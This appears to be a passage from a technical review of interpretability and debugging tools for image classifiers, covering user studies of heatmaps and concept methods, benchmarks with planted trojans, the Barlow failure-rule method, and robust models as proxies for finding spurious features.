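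Training-image ranking can help a user find the tag if they start from a tagged image, because more of the top-ranked training images then have tags too. However, more of them also belong to the correct class, which is normally a good sign. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this may give users "illusory confidence" in a faulty model.

### Ratings from 200 people

They then recruited 200 people and warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. Everyone rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as in 2020, with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV, ranked training images, or only the predictions. These are the median ratings:

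| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, and that with one, only TCAV led people to reject the faulty models. They count a method as effective if it led people to reject the model, and by that standard their conclusion holds. If a hospital had asked these raters about its knee classifier, they would have answered "maybe".

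The explanations did have some effect, though. Without a warning, people who saw any type of explanation rated faulty models 3, while people who saw only predictions rated them 4. The paper reports the lower ratings as statistically significant. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered ratings only for the faulty models, and sound models still got a 4. Ranked training images lowered ratings for both, which suggests that people became doubtful of models in general more than they detected the faulty ones.

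A one-point difference on this scale is weak evidence either way. People who were warned but saw no explanation rated the faulty models higher than the sound ones (4 against 3), and heatmaps can't account for that difference because these people saw none. The ratings also don't show whether anyone spotted the tag. Someone could give a model a 3 because its heatmaps look messy, without having found a fault that an engineer could fix.

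The raters were not much like the engineer either, since only about half had ever trained a model. Thirty described themselves as machine-learning researchers and 21 as practitioners, while 52 had no familiarity with the field. The medians pool all the raters, so we can learn little from them about what a professional would do with an afternoon and the freedom to choose her own images.

### Spotting a wrong answer is a different task

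Heatmaps may still help people decide whether to trust a single prediction. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier had labelled an image correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

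On natural photographs of everyday things, the classifier alone, using a cutoff on its confidence, made the right decision 80.8% of the time. People who saw its confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time. On dog breeds, which most people know less well, people with confidence scores or heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone (about 76% against 81%). People who saw similar training images reached 82.9%, slightly better than the classifier.

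One of the heatmaps came from a separate network that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. In the full test on everyday things, which included adversarial images, people scored 72.1% with this map. They scored 72.6% and 73.9% with the two maps that described the classifier, and the differences were not statistically significant. So a map that contains no information about the model can help people as much as a real explanation does. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg object to judging an explanation's faithfulness by how well people perform with it.

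The adversarial images were used here only as test inputs, not as explanations. Showing people a heatmap or similar training images alongside the adversarial dog images tended to make them agree with the classifier's wrong answer.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers, who averaged 76.7% with similar training images and 68.0% with heatmaps. Each group had five or six people, so the difference is only suggestive. Real images give people something concrete to compare, and an engineer who saw three "arthritis" X-rays beside her own might notice that they all have tags. But ranked training images did not help the raters in the 2022 study tell faulty models from sound ones.

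The bigger difference is the task. A shortcut is most dangerous while it produces right answers. Someone could correctly approve every prediction the knee classifier makes on X-rays from its own hospital and never learn that it relies on the tag.

### Information that people may not see

Maps from faulty and sound models differed on clean images, so people may have failed because they couldn't see the difference. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations contain information that distinguishes faulty models from sound ones. They replaced the person with a second classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether the model behind it is faulty.

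They worked with two sets of simple computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. For each signal they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models. Explanations from 70 models of each kind served to train the second classifier, and explanations from the remaining 60 models served to test it. If the second classifier were ideal, its average loss, in bits, would be

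$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{JS}(E_{\text{faulty}}, E_{\text{sound}}).$$

Here $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of explanations for faulty models and for sound models. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In practice the second classifiers were not ideal, so the Explainer Divergence Score is their accuracy, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

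Heatmaps from integrated gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83 on dSprites and 0.99 to 1.00 on 3dshapes. Influential training images scored 0.80 to 0.89 on dSprites and 0.68 to 0.87 on 3dshapes. Concept methods scored lowest but still beat chance. Explanations of faulty models can therefore differ systematically from explanations of sound models, even on images without the planted signal.

The engineer can't easily use this difference. The second classifier had learned from 140 models, some with known faults and some with none, and the faulty ones all had the same planted signal as the faulty models in the test. She has one classifier and no such collection, and to build the collection she would already need to suspect which signal to plant.

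The second classifier also seems to have detected something in the heatmaps other than the stripe. For dSprites, Cardozo and colleagues constructed artificial "ideal" heatmaps that mark the stripe wherever it should matter and the shape everywhere else. On stripeless images from the unaffected class, these ideal heatmaps contained nothing the second classifier could use, and it scored 0.49. With real heatmaps from models with the stripe fault, it scored 0.69 on the same kind of image and nearly 1.00 on 3dshapes. Training on faulty data apparently changes a network in ways that affect its heatmaps even for images where the fault plays no part. Detecting those changes could warn people that a model has a fault, but it wouldn't show them that the fault involves a stripe.

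Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't perceive this information. They may be right, but they report no user study, so the claim is their own judgement of the maps.

They also got a similarity index of 0.996 on the cause-for-concern measure when they compared heatmaps of pure noise, whereas Adebayo and colleagues got almost zero for random images. The two groups presumably computed or scaled the index differently, so a value of 0.35 has no fixed meaning across papers. This is another reason to compare two sound models.

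### Practitioners who did find faults

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) got a more encouraging result in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*. They gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with a classifier for ten bird species. In the scenario, an intern had built the classifier and left, and each practitioner had to decide whether the company could deploy it and what to improve.

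The researchers had arranged the training photographs so that every gila woodpecker, and no other bird, appeared with a cactus. The classifier also recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them. Other faults involved features that belong to the bird but don't cover the whole species. For instance, male pine grosbeaks are red and females are yellow, but most of the ones in the training photographs were red.

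The practitioners had much more than a heatmap. Crowd workers had named what the SmoothGrad maps highlighted, and software turned those names into tables showing how often "cactus", for example, occurred with a prediction of gila woodpecker. The practitioners could also sort images by type of error, query particular features and read what a bird expert would look for.

Two-thirds of the participants identified bugs. Each bug counted as one point with a suitable remedy and half a point without one, and the average score was 3.5, with a maximum of 7. The study had no group without explanations, so participants might have found some of these bugs from the photographs and error counts alone. After a period of free exploration, the researchers also raised four particular failures with each participant, so the scores combine bugs found with and without prompting. The plots leave out three experienced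 practitioners who identified fewer than two bugs, because their idea of debugging differed from the one the tool supports.

Some test photographs of gila woodpeckers had no cactus, so the classifier got them wrong and the error counts showed where to look. It got the mergansers right because their test photographs had water, like the training ones. Balayn and colleagues report that participants did not think of faults behind correct predictions "except when nudged". The knee classifier's reliance on the hospital tag is this kind of fault. This part of the Delft study is the closest to the engineer's problem, and its result is consistent with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that people usually need someone to raise the possibility first.

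There were exceptions. Some practitioners were investigating an error when they noticed odd heatmaps among the correctly classified images beside it. Others read through the tables for the whole dataset and stopped at words like "water", which don't belong in a description of a bird. A table showing that the heatmaps for one species repeatedly highlight water is harder to dismiss than a single heatmap that highlights the background.

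But those tables are only as reliable as the heatmaps they were built from. The crowd workers named what the heatmaps highlighted, which may not be what the classifier used. If someone built the same tables from the knee heatmaps in the 2022 study, "tag" might well appear even for the models that didn't rely on the tag. Only two practitioners asked how the heatmaps worked, and only four questioned whether the tables were faithful. Some guessed at a fault from a few images and proposed the wrong repair without checking further. One decided that the classifier was biased towards colour, looked at more species to confirm it, and stopped looking for other faults.

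The two 2022 studies don't really contradict each other. The Delft participants all had experience in machine learning, and they had an hour, a page of expert knowledge and instructions to identify what needed fixing. Most of the 200 raters were not practitioners, and they had to say how strongly they would recommend a model. Naming a cactus and rejecting a classifier are separate tasks, and a person could do either without the other. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warned that such evaluations might not transfer to real-world debugging, and proposed a shared collection of decoy datasets and deliberately faulty models. With such a collection, researchers could test both kinds of participant on the same fault and find out whether experience, time or the tables made the difference.

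The Delft practitioners' most harmful habit was looking mainly at errors. An attack might help with this, because it can start from a correct prediction and search for an edit to the image that would change the prediction. The attack can also add a tag to a clean X-ray. But the engineer would still have to recognise the tag in the resulting image and be suspicious of it, and the people in these studies often had trouble doing that even with an ordinary photograph.

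## Do attack-based tools help people find faults that were planted?

When a tool finds an apparent fault in a real classifier, researchers have no complete list of the classifier's faults to check it against. The fault may be trivial or an artefact of the search, and the tool may have missed worse ones. Researchers get around this by planting a *trojan*, a fault in which a particular *trigger* feature makes the model give a wrong output they chose in advance.

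Like trojans, the planted shortcuts in the bird and X-ray studies gave researchers a known answer, but those shortcuts appeared throughout one class of the training images. Trojan triggers are rare, and an engineer's test images may contain none. Feature synthesis is meant for that situation, so attack-based tools ought to do well on tests that use trojans.

### Twelve trojans in one classifier

For their 2023 benchmark, Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They altered or relabelled a tiny share of the training images, then trained the network for two more passes through the training set. A trojan's success rate is how often its trigger produces the planted answer on images held back from training.

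| Kind of trojan | What sets it off | Triggers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted anywhere in the image | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in the texture of another | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that really is in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

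The target classes were picked at random, so the triggers are unrelated to the labels they produce. A fork triggers the label "cicada", and a sandwich triggers "cellphone". Half of the patch and style trojans work only on images of one class. For example, a green star causes a wallet to be labeled as an orangutan. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

The natural-feature trojans were planted by changing only labels, so that some photographs that already contained a fork were labeled "cicada". This is close to how a classifier picks up a real shortcut. The knee classifier learned the hospital tag the same way, from images that already contained it, even though the tag looks like a patch.

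### Heatmaps against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues first tested feature attribution, and made the test easier by using images that already contained a patch trigger. They ran 16 methods on 100 of these images and measured how well each heatmap correlated with the trigger's true position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which traces outlines in the picture without using the model.

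Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector on both networks that Casper and colleagues tried. Five other methods beat it on average, though not by much. Occlusion covers one part of the image after another and records how much the output changes, so it is a small experiment on the model, like painting out the tag. Casper and colleagues warn that it has known trouble with very small features, very large features and combinations of features.

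Correlation across every pixel is a strict standard. A heatmap that is brightest on the smiley face could still score badly because of clutter elsewhere, even though a person might spot the face. But a bright spot may mark something the model doesn't use, as with the hospital tag.

### What 1,000 people recognised

They then tested nine feature synthesis tools, which received the model and the target class but no images containing the trigger. Four were versions of feature visualisation. Two made patches with a generator, one by altering the generator's internal values and the other by retraining it. The remaining three were plain adversarial patches, a security tool called TABOR that reconstructs triggers, and a new method called SNAFUE. Each tool made 100 images per trojan, and people saw the ten that scored best on the tool's own measure.

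A thousand people took part, 100 in each of ten surveys. Nine surveys covered one tool each, and the tenth showed the output of all nine tools. For every trojan, people looked at the images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options resembled the right one in colour or meaning.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives the best score as 49%. SNAFUE, one version of feature visualisation and the two generator methods did best, while TABOR and two other versions of feature visualisation did worst. The survey that combined all nine tools had the highest score, but not by a statistically significant margin. No tool worked for the style triggers.

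Some of the correct answers must have been lucky. If a share $k$ of people recognised the trigger and everyone else guessed evenly among the eight options, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{8} = 0.49, \qquad k \approx 0.42.$$

Scores also differed widely between kinds of trigger, which the average doesn't show. If people were only guessing on the four style trojans, an overall score of 49% would mean about 67% on the other eight, which would be a good result for people who had never seen the model or any image containing the trigger.

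Guesses may not be spread evenly across the options, however. Casper and colleagues noticed that people seemed to do well with TABOR's images on some style trojans, even though the images looked essentially like noise. They suspect that the noise looked more like the right option than the wrong ones. Nobody would have answered "elephant skin" if they had been shown the same noise without a list of options.

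SNAFUE is meant to make the result easier to describe. It first makes synthetic patches, then searches about 265,000 ordinary image patches for ones that activate the network in a similar way, and keeps those that fool the network best. People see real objects that the method has already put through a copy/paste test. As a check, Casper and colleagues added the actual patch triggers to the collection. SNAFUE ranked the right trigger in its top ten for only two of the four trojans.

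SNAFUE also found that pasting a cat onto an envelope tends to make a smaller network, one with no trojans, classify the image as "carton". This looks like a real fault that a person can state in a sentence. But nobody has a list of that network's faults, so we can't say what share of them SNAFUE finds or whether this is one of the important ones.

### Naming the trigger without a list

The 2024 competition also included a harder task. The network contained four more natural-feature trojans with secret triggers, and entrants had to name the triggers using any method they liked. They knew the target classes but had no list of possible triggers to choose from.

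| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |

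Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. These triggers worked only 18% to 40% of the time, so people can find a trojan even when its trigger usually fails. The people guessing were specialists, mostly using methods they had developed themselves, so their results are better evidence of what is possible with the tools than of what an ordinary engineer would manage.

Both entries that found all four compared the trojaned network with a clean one. RFLA-Gen2 retrains a generator to make patches and also compares the two networks' predictions. TextCAVs, which is not an attack, is a version of TCAV that takes concepts as words instead of example images. It lists the concepts that matter to the trojaned network but not to a clean network trained on the same task. She has no clean version of the knee classifier, and a second classifier trained on the same X-rays would probably learn to rely on the same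 tag.

FEUD and Prototype Generation search using only the trojaned network, and each found three trojans. FEUD reconstructs a trigger with an attack, describes it in words and redraws it with a diffusion model. Prototype Generation looks for varied images that the network strongly associates with the target class. In its developers' tests, the obvious version of this search tended to hide the trojan among features the class really has, and changing the objective only partly fixed this. A search for "arthritis" could similarly return ten pictures of bone spurs, none of them showing a tag.

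Some of the wrong guesses were close to the class they were meant to explain: boxing gloves go with punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum. SNAFUE may well have found things that push the network towards those answers, which counted as wrong in the competition only because nobody had planted them. Researchers who plant a fault know one thing the model relies on, but they don't have a complete list.

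RFLA-Gen2 also set a new record on the original survey. Across the benchmark and the competition, people have found each patch and natural-feature trojan with the help of at least one method, but the style trojans remain unsolved.

### Measuring whether an explanation is unusual

A clean network is also central to Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*. They took 12 sound ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting values, along with 24 networks that had something wrong with them. If $z$ is the suspect network's explanation of an image, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the sound networks' explanations of it, and $d$ is a measure of how different two pictures look, the anomaly score is

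$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}.$$

The denominator is how much fault-free networks ordinarily differ from one another. The hospital-tag experiment lacked this comparison. A method detects a faulty network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary images is higher than every fault-free network's average.

All five methods detected nearly every network whose accuracy had visibly dropped, but a test set would have revealed those anyway. On networks that looked normal until they met particular inputs, the results were patchy:

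| Method | Trojans (6 networks) | Class number printed on training images (4) | One class missing from training (3) | Faces blurred in training (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM highlights broad regions using the network's last layers, and guided Grad-CAM combines it with guided backpropagation. Only caricatures come from a search. They are synthetic images that activate a layer in the same way as the original photograph, and they detected all six trojaned networks without an image of the trigger.

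But an unusual picture doesn't show what is wrong. Denain and Steinhardt added the triggers to some images and tested whether those images had higher anomaly scores than clean ones. The four heatmap methods separated the two groups almost perfectly. Caricatures, the search-based method, were best at showing that a network had a trojan, but when tested layer by layer on this task they were mostly close to chance.

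The counts also depend on the measure used to compare two pictures. Guided backpropagation detected four of the six trojaned networks with the main measure, one with a second, and five with a third. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the measure rather than the explanations.

### Counterfactual images against a plain grid

Casper and colleagues did not include a group that saw only ordinary photographs and the model's answers. This matters most for the natural-feature trojans, because an engineer looking through the photographs labelled "cicada" might notice the forks without any tool.

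Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, did include such a group, but they studied counterfactual images rather than trojans. They drew two kinds of block animal that differ in the position of their legs, and planted biases in the animals' colour and the shape of the blocks. Their classifier is an invertible network, which can turn its internal features back into a picture. To make a counterfactual, they move the features in the direction that changes the classifier's answer and run the network backwards, so they need no separate generator.

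In one study, 240 people were each assigned to see counterfactuals, automatically discovered concepts, or a plain grid of images sorted by the classifier's output. Everyone judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. People with counterfactuals were right 84.5% of the time and people with the grid 80.8%, which is not a significant difference. People with concepts were right 32.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

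Counterfactuals did help with the colour bias, which 82% of people found, against 59% with the grid. They did worse on the background, which 79% correctly called irrelevant, against 96% with the grid. The counterfactuals slightly changed the background's colour along with everything else, and some people took the change as a clue. (The comparisons for single attributes were not part of the plan that Sixt and colleagues registered in advance.)

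Those people were partly right. Changing only the background flipped 2.6% of the classifier's answers, and changing block shape, which counted as relevant, flipped 3.9%. The difference is that only shape pushed the answers in a fairly consistent direction. Even when researchers plant the faults, they have to decide how much influence counts as reliance.

### AI agents as the people searching

More recent work uses AI agents to do the search. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic has long since superseded. The agent proposes an attribute the model may rely on, generates or edits images with and without it, compares the model's scores and revises its idea. It still searches for inputs that change the output, but it is guided by a language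 model's suggestions instead of gradients, and it produces a sentence that someone can test.

The agent was tested on 130 models with planted reliances, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach. A separate language model judged which description was closer to the truth. At the stronger setting, it preferred the agent's description to each rival tool's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Ten further models relied on two attributes. The agent found both in four out of five cases when the model needed both, but in only one out of five when either was enough, probably because it stopped once it had a working answer. A classifier that answers "arthritis" when an image contains either a tag or a bone spur would be an example of the harder case.

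Each benchmark model combined an object detector with an attribute detector and lowered the score when the attribute was missing. Its reliance was built in, which presumably makes the fault cleaner than one learned in training. Because every model had a planted reliance, the benchmark can't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a sound model.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, did check for false alarms. They planted engineering faults, such as reversed colour channels or weights stored in the wrong order, in vision models and gave these, along with sound models, to agents running on Claude Opus 5.5. The agents repaired 123 of 162 faulty models, wrongly declared 12 others sound, and left all 21 sound models alone. They read the weights and measured activations inside the network, without using attack-derived explanations. All 12 misses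 came on models with no trustworthy record of normal activations. For one type of network, agents missed four of 12 faults without such a record and none when the researchers supplied one.

This approach probably wouldn't catch the hospital tag. The record of a network's normal activations comes from training, when the knee classifier learned the tag, so its activations on X-rays from the same hospitals would look normal.

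### How much a planted fault can tell us

The survey participants had an easier job than the engineer because they knew a fault existed, the tools were already targeting the right class, and the list of options included the trigger. They also didn't have to decide whether a feature was suspicious, which many of the 200 raters in the hospital-tag study seem to have struggled to do.

Searching every class would also produce false leads. Suppose 12 of 1,000 classes have trojans, and a tool reveals half of them but also shows something odd for 5% of the sound classes. The engineer then has to sort six real faults from about 49 false leads. The burden is much smaller for a classifier with only a few possible answers, like hers.

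Trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so Casper and colleagues say finding them may be much easier than real debugging. They also caution that it is unclear how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a tool. These points are in tension, because failing an easy test ought to count for more. Denain and Steinhardt make this argument about their own tests, which they designed to be easy to pass.

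The better reason for caution is that Casper and colleagues used only 12 trojans and one style of question, so a tool's score could depend on which wrong options appeared beside the right one. That is enough to explain a gap of a few points between two tools, but it is a much weaker explanation for the style trojans, where nine tools and then four competition entries all fell short even though most of the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. People may be unable to use these pictures to recognise a fault that changes the look of a whole image, such as a scanner's contrast or the background blur that heatmaps also missed.

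## How is a robust model used to explain another model's failures?

The tools in the trojan benchmark run their searches on the classifier being inspected, which can easily produce noise if that classifier is an ordinary network. Barlow, a method by Singla and colleagues, instead takes readable features from a separate robust model and uses the inspected classifier only for its record of right and wrong answers.

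### From features to a failure rule

Suppose an engineer wants to know why a classifier fails on purses. She collects the training photographs labelled "purse" and runs them through a robust ResNet-50, whose last internal layer turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers, or features. She runs the same photographs through the classifier she is inspecting and notes which ones it gets wrong.

Barlow keeps the 20 features that have the highest *mutual information* with the classifier's errors. Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature's strength reduces uncertainty about whether the classifier was wrong. Barlow then fits a shallow *decision tree*, which sorts the photographs into groups, called *leaves*, by whether certain features are above or below a threshold strength. A leaf with an unusually high error rate gives the engineer a candidate rule for when the classifier fails.

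At this point the rule refers to a feature by its position in a list. To help a person name it, Barlow shows the photographs that activate the feature most, heatmaps of where it responds, and copies of the photographs that a feature attack has altered to amplify the feature.

The attack therefore only helps with naming. It produces a picture of what the robust network responds to, and someone could make that picture without running the inspected classifier.

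### Purses without buckles

Singla and colleagues use three measures. Let a class contain $N$ photographs and $E$ errors, and let leaf $l$ contain $n_l$ of the photographs and $e_l$ of the errors. Then

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{e_l}{n_l}, \qquad \text{error coverage} = \frac{e_l}{E}, \qquad \text{average leaf error rate} = \sum_l \frac{e_l}{E}\cdot\frac{e_l}{n_l}.$$

A leaf with a high error rate may hold only a few photographs, so error coverage measures what share of the class's errors fall in it. The average leaf error rate weights each leaf's error rate by that share. It is higher than the class's base error rate whenever the tree splits the photographs into leaves with different error rates. Weighting by each leaf's share of the photographs instead would always give the base error rate.

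For purses, the base error rate was 0.3085. It rose to 0.4179 when a feature that people read as a buckle was low, and that leaf held 0.6409 of the errors. These figures are enough to work out the other leaf. The low-buckle leaf must contain $0.6409 \times 0.3085 / 0.4179 = 0.473$ of the photographs, which leaves 0.527 of the photographs and 0.3591 of the errors. The other leaf's error rate is therefore

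$$\frac{0.3591 \times 0.3085}{0.527} \approx 0.21.$$

All the numbers fit a class of 1,300 photographs, the usual size in ImageNet:

| Leaf | Photographs | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle feature low | 615 | 257 | 0.4179 | 0.6409 |
| Buckle feature high | 685 | 144 | 0.2102 | 0.3591 |
| Whole class | 1,300 | 401 | 0.3085 | 1 |

The average leaf error rate is $0.6409 \times 0.4179 + 0.3591 \times 0.2102 = 0.3433$, which matches the published figure.

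The classifier is thus about twice as likely to fail when the buckle feature is low. With these counts the gap is about eight standard errors, so searching 2,048 features and every possible threshold would almost never produce it by chance. But the classifier still gets 58% of the low-buckle photographs right, and more than a third of its errors occur when the feature is high, so it does not recognise purses by their buckles alone.

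### The features may describe only the data

Singla and colleagues concede that, when the inspected model is not robust, the features may be only "attributes of the data". The table shows the inspected classifier's errors, but the "buckle" feature comes from the robust network, and a person named it after looking at that network's pictures. The rule can accurately describe where the errors fall even if the inspected classifier computes nothing like a buckle detector.

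Suppose the classifier ignores buckles but mislabels half the photographs in which the purse is small and 15% of the rest. Buckles are hard to see on small purses, so small purses might make up 77% of the low-buckle leaf and 17% of the other. The error rates would be 42% and 21%, the same as in the table. Painting the buckles out of some photographs would separate the two explanations, because only a classifier that relies on buckles should make more mistakes as a result. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational and leave causal tests for later work.

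*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar distinction for Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among input features. One version of the calculation preserves the correlations between features in the data, and the other breaks them to isolate what the model uses. The paper argues that the right choice depends on the application.

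The same is true of the purse rule. If the engineer wants to warn users or collect more training photographs, she only needs to know where the errors are. New photographs like those in the low-buckle leaf would probably help under either explanation, since many would also show small purses. If she instead adds close-ups of purses without buckles, she is assuming that the buckle is the cause.

The rules do respond to the inspected model as well as to the data. For purses and for tiger cats, Barlow's top rule for an ordinary network differed from its top rule for the robust one. Singla and colleagues also counted the classes for which Barlow found a useful failure rule when it grouped photographs by their true label:

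| Depth of the tree | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.596 | 0.977 |
| Three successive thresholds | 0.900 | 0.899 |

With one threshold, Barlow was much more successful on the robust model. We would expect this if the features suit that model better, since it computes its answers directly from them. Part of the gap may arise because robust models make more errors, which gives the tree more examples of failure to learn from.

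The gap disappears at depth three, but this doesn't show that the ordinary model uses the same features. A tree with more thresholds can pick out a group of photographs by combining several attributes, even if none of them caused the errors. Longer rules are also harder to test. An engineer can test a rule about a buckle by painting it out, but if the rule involves a faint buckle, a dark background and a missing hand, she has several edits to try and no obvious order for them.

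Deeper trees are also more likely to fit chance patterns because each leaf holds fewer photographs, and Barlow works from the training set. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes a stricter procedure as standard in later work, in which researchers find the high-error groups on validation data and measure them on separate test data. It also replaces the robust network with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

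Other recent tools go further in that direction. *HiBug2* (2025) recounts that researchers first clustered failures and then described the clusters, but later had multimodal models tag the images with attributes before grouping them. *GH-ESD* (2025), from Apple, uses language models to propose failure hypotheses and tests them statistically against a vision model's errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores its groups against known failure groups.

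When the attributes are given as words, nobody needs an amplified image to name them, so the adversarial attack is unnecessary. Barlow's main limitation still applies, because a tag such as "small" or "outdoors" describes the photographs, and finding more errors among photographs with that tag doesn't establish that the inspected model relies on the attribute.

### What people could do with the pictures

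In a study with 312 crowd workers and 1,200 visualisations, Singla and colleagues tested whether people could understand the features. The workers preferred the heatmaps to the feature attacks, so the attack-based part of Barlow was not the part they found most helpful. Preference doesn't measure accuracy, though, and when a heatmap covers two things, an amplified image may occasionally show which one is the feature.

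The study didn't compare the robust model's features with those of an ordinary model, although people use robust models because their features should be easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) later tested a version of this claim on more than 1,900 people. Participants saw two photographs and picked the one they thought more strongly activated a particular unit in a network. To help them, the researchers showed them examples that activated the unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, using either real photographs or synthetic images.

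Synthetic images helped people significantly more when they came from a robust ResNet-50 than from an ordinary one, so adversarial training seems to make them more readable. Real photographs still helped far more. With them, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most differences between the nine networks were not statistically significant. Scores dropped sharply when the two photographs were less extreme, so even real examples gave people only a rough idea of what a unit does.

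This weakens the case for a proxy. If people understand features mostly from real photographs, the engineer could use the features of the classifier she is inspecting and would not need to ask whether another model's features apply to it. However, the experiment covered units from many layers, while Barlow uses only the last one, and participants chose between two photographs, which is easier than naming a feature.

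Singla and colleagues also ran sessions in which 14 practitioners at Microsoft studied the failure rules and suggested what to do about them. These sessions are the closest Barlow came to a test of debugging. But the practitioners inspected the robust model itself, so the features they saw were part of the model whose failures they were explaining. The sessions therefore can't show whether the method helps with the ordinary models that most engineers use, where the features may describe only the data.

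The practitioners also only proposed remedies, and nobody carried them out to see whether the failures went away. Collecting more photographs of purses without buckles may be a sensible suggestion, but an experienced engineer might have made it after a brief look through the misclassified purses. Showing that Barlow leads to better repairs would require retraining the model on each suggestion and comparing the results.

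### Testing the features on the inspected model

Singla and Feizi point out another limitation of Barlow in *Salient ImageNet* (2021). Barlow starts from errors, so it finds nothing if a classifier gets every image right for a spurious reason. If every arthritic knee in the engineer's data has a hospital tag and no healthy one does, a classifier that relies on the tag makes no mistakes. The mutual information between the tag and failure is then zero, so the tree has nothing to explain.

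Singla and Feizi ignore errors when they choose features. For each class, they rank the robust model's features by their average contribution to the model's score for that class, and keep the top five. Crowd workers examined 1,160 of these features across 232 ImageNet classes and judged 160 to be spurious because they showed the background or a separate object.

Singla and Feizi then tested the features on ordinary classifiers. They used the robust model's heatmaps to locate a feature in a photograph, added noise to that region, and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell. For the class "drake", an ordinary ResNet-50 was 95.4% accurate on the original photographs. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6.

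Unlike Barlow's tree, this provides evidence about the inspected classifier itself. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the noise alone may disrupt the network, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they matched the overall amount of noise between regions.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, test the inspected classifier with real photographs. They also find candidate spurious features with a robust ResNet-50, but combine its features into directions along which the images of one class vary most. They start each search from a plain grey image, so that nothing in the result comes from an existing photograph. For "hummingbird", one search produced a bird feeder with no bird. One researcher went through all 1,000 ImageNet classes in about 13 hours, and 322 spurious features remained after a second person checked the findings.

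They then looked for photographs that contained the spurious feature but not the object. Three ordinary classifiers labelled pictures of empty bird feeders "hummingbird", and did the same for some pictures of bees on feeders, even though "bee" is an available label. An engineer can run this test on any classifier trained on the same classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that such features are mainly a problem of the training set. If so, that is a reason to use a robust model as a proxy for other models trained on the same data. For example, if feeders appear with hummingbirds in the training photographs, many models may learn the association, and a robust model is a convenient way to notice it.

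Models differ in how strongly they have learned a spurious feature. For 100 of these features, Neuhaus and colleagues measured how often a classifier gives a photograph of the class a higher score than a photograph with only the spurious feature. A value of 1 would mean it always does. Their robust model averaged 0.630, ordinary models trained on the same 1,000 classes averaged between 0.803 and 0.882, and the best model trained on a much larger set of classes averaged 0.943.

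The robust model scored low partly because of how the photographs were chosen. They were ranked by the robust model's own response to the feature, and only those that at least two of four classifiers had already mislabelled were kept. Robust training may also contribute, since *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier work in which adversarial training increased reliance on spurious features. A robust model used as a proxy could therefore lead an engineer to a real pattern in her data and still exaggerate how much it matters to her classifier, so she would need to run the feeder photographs through that classifier before reporting a fault.

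## Do robust and ordinary models rely on the same features?
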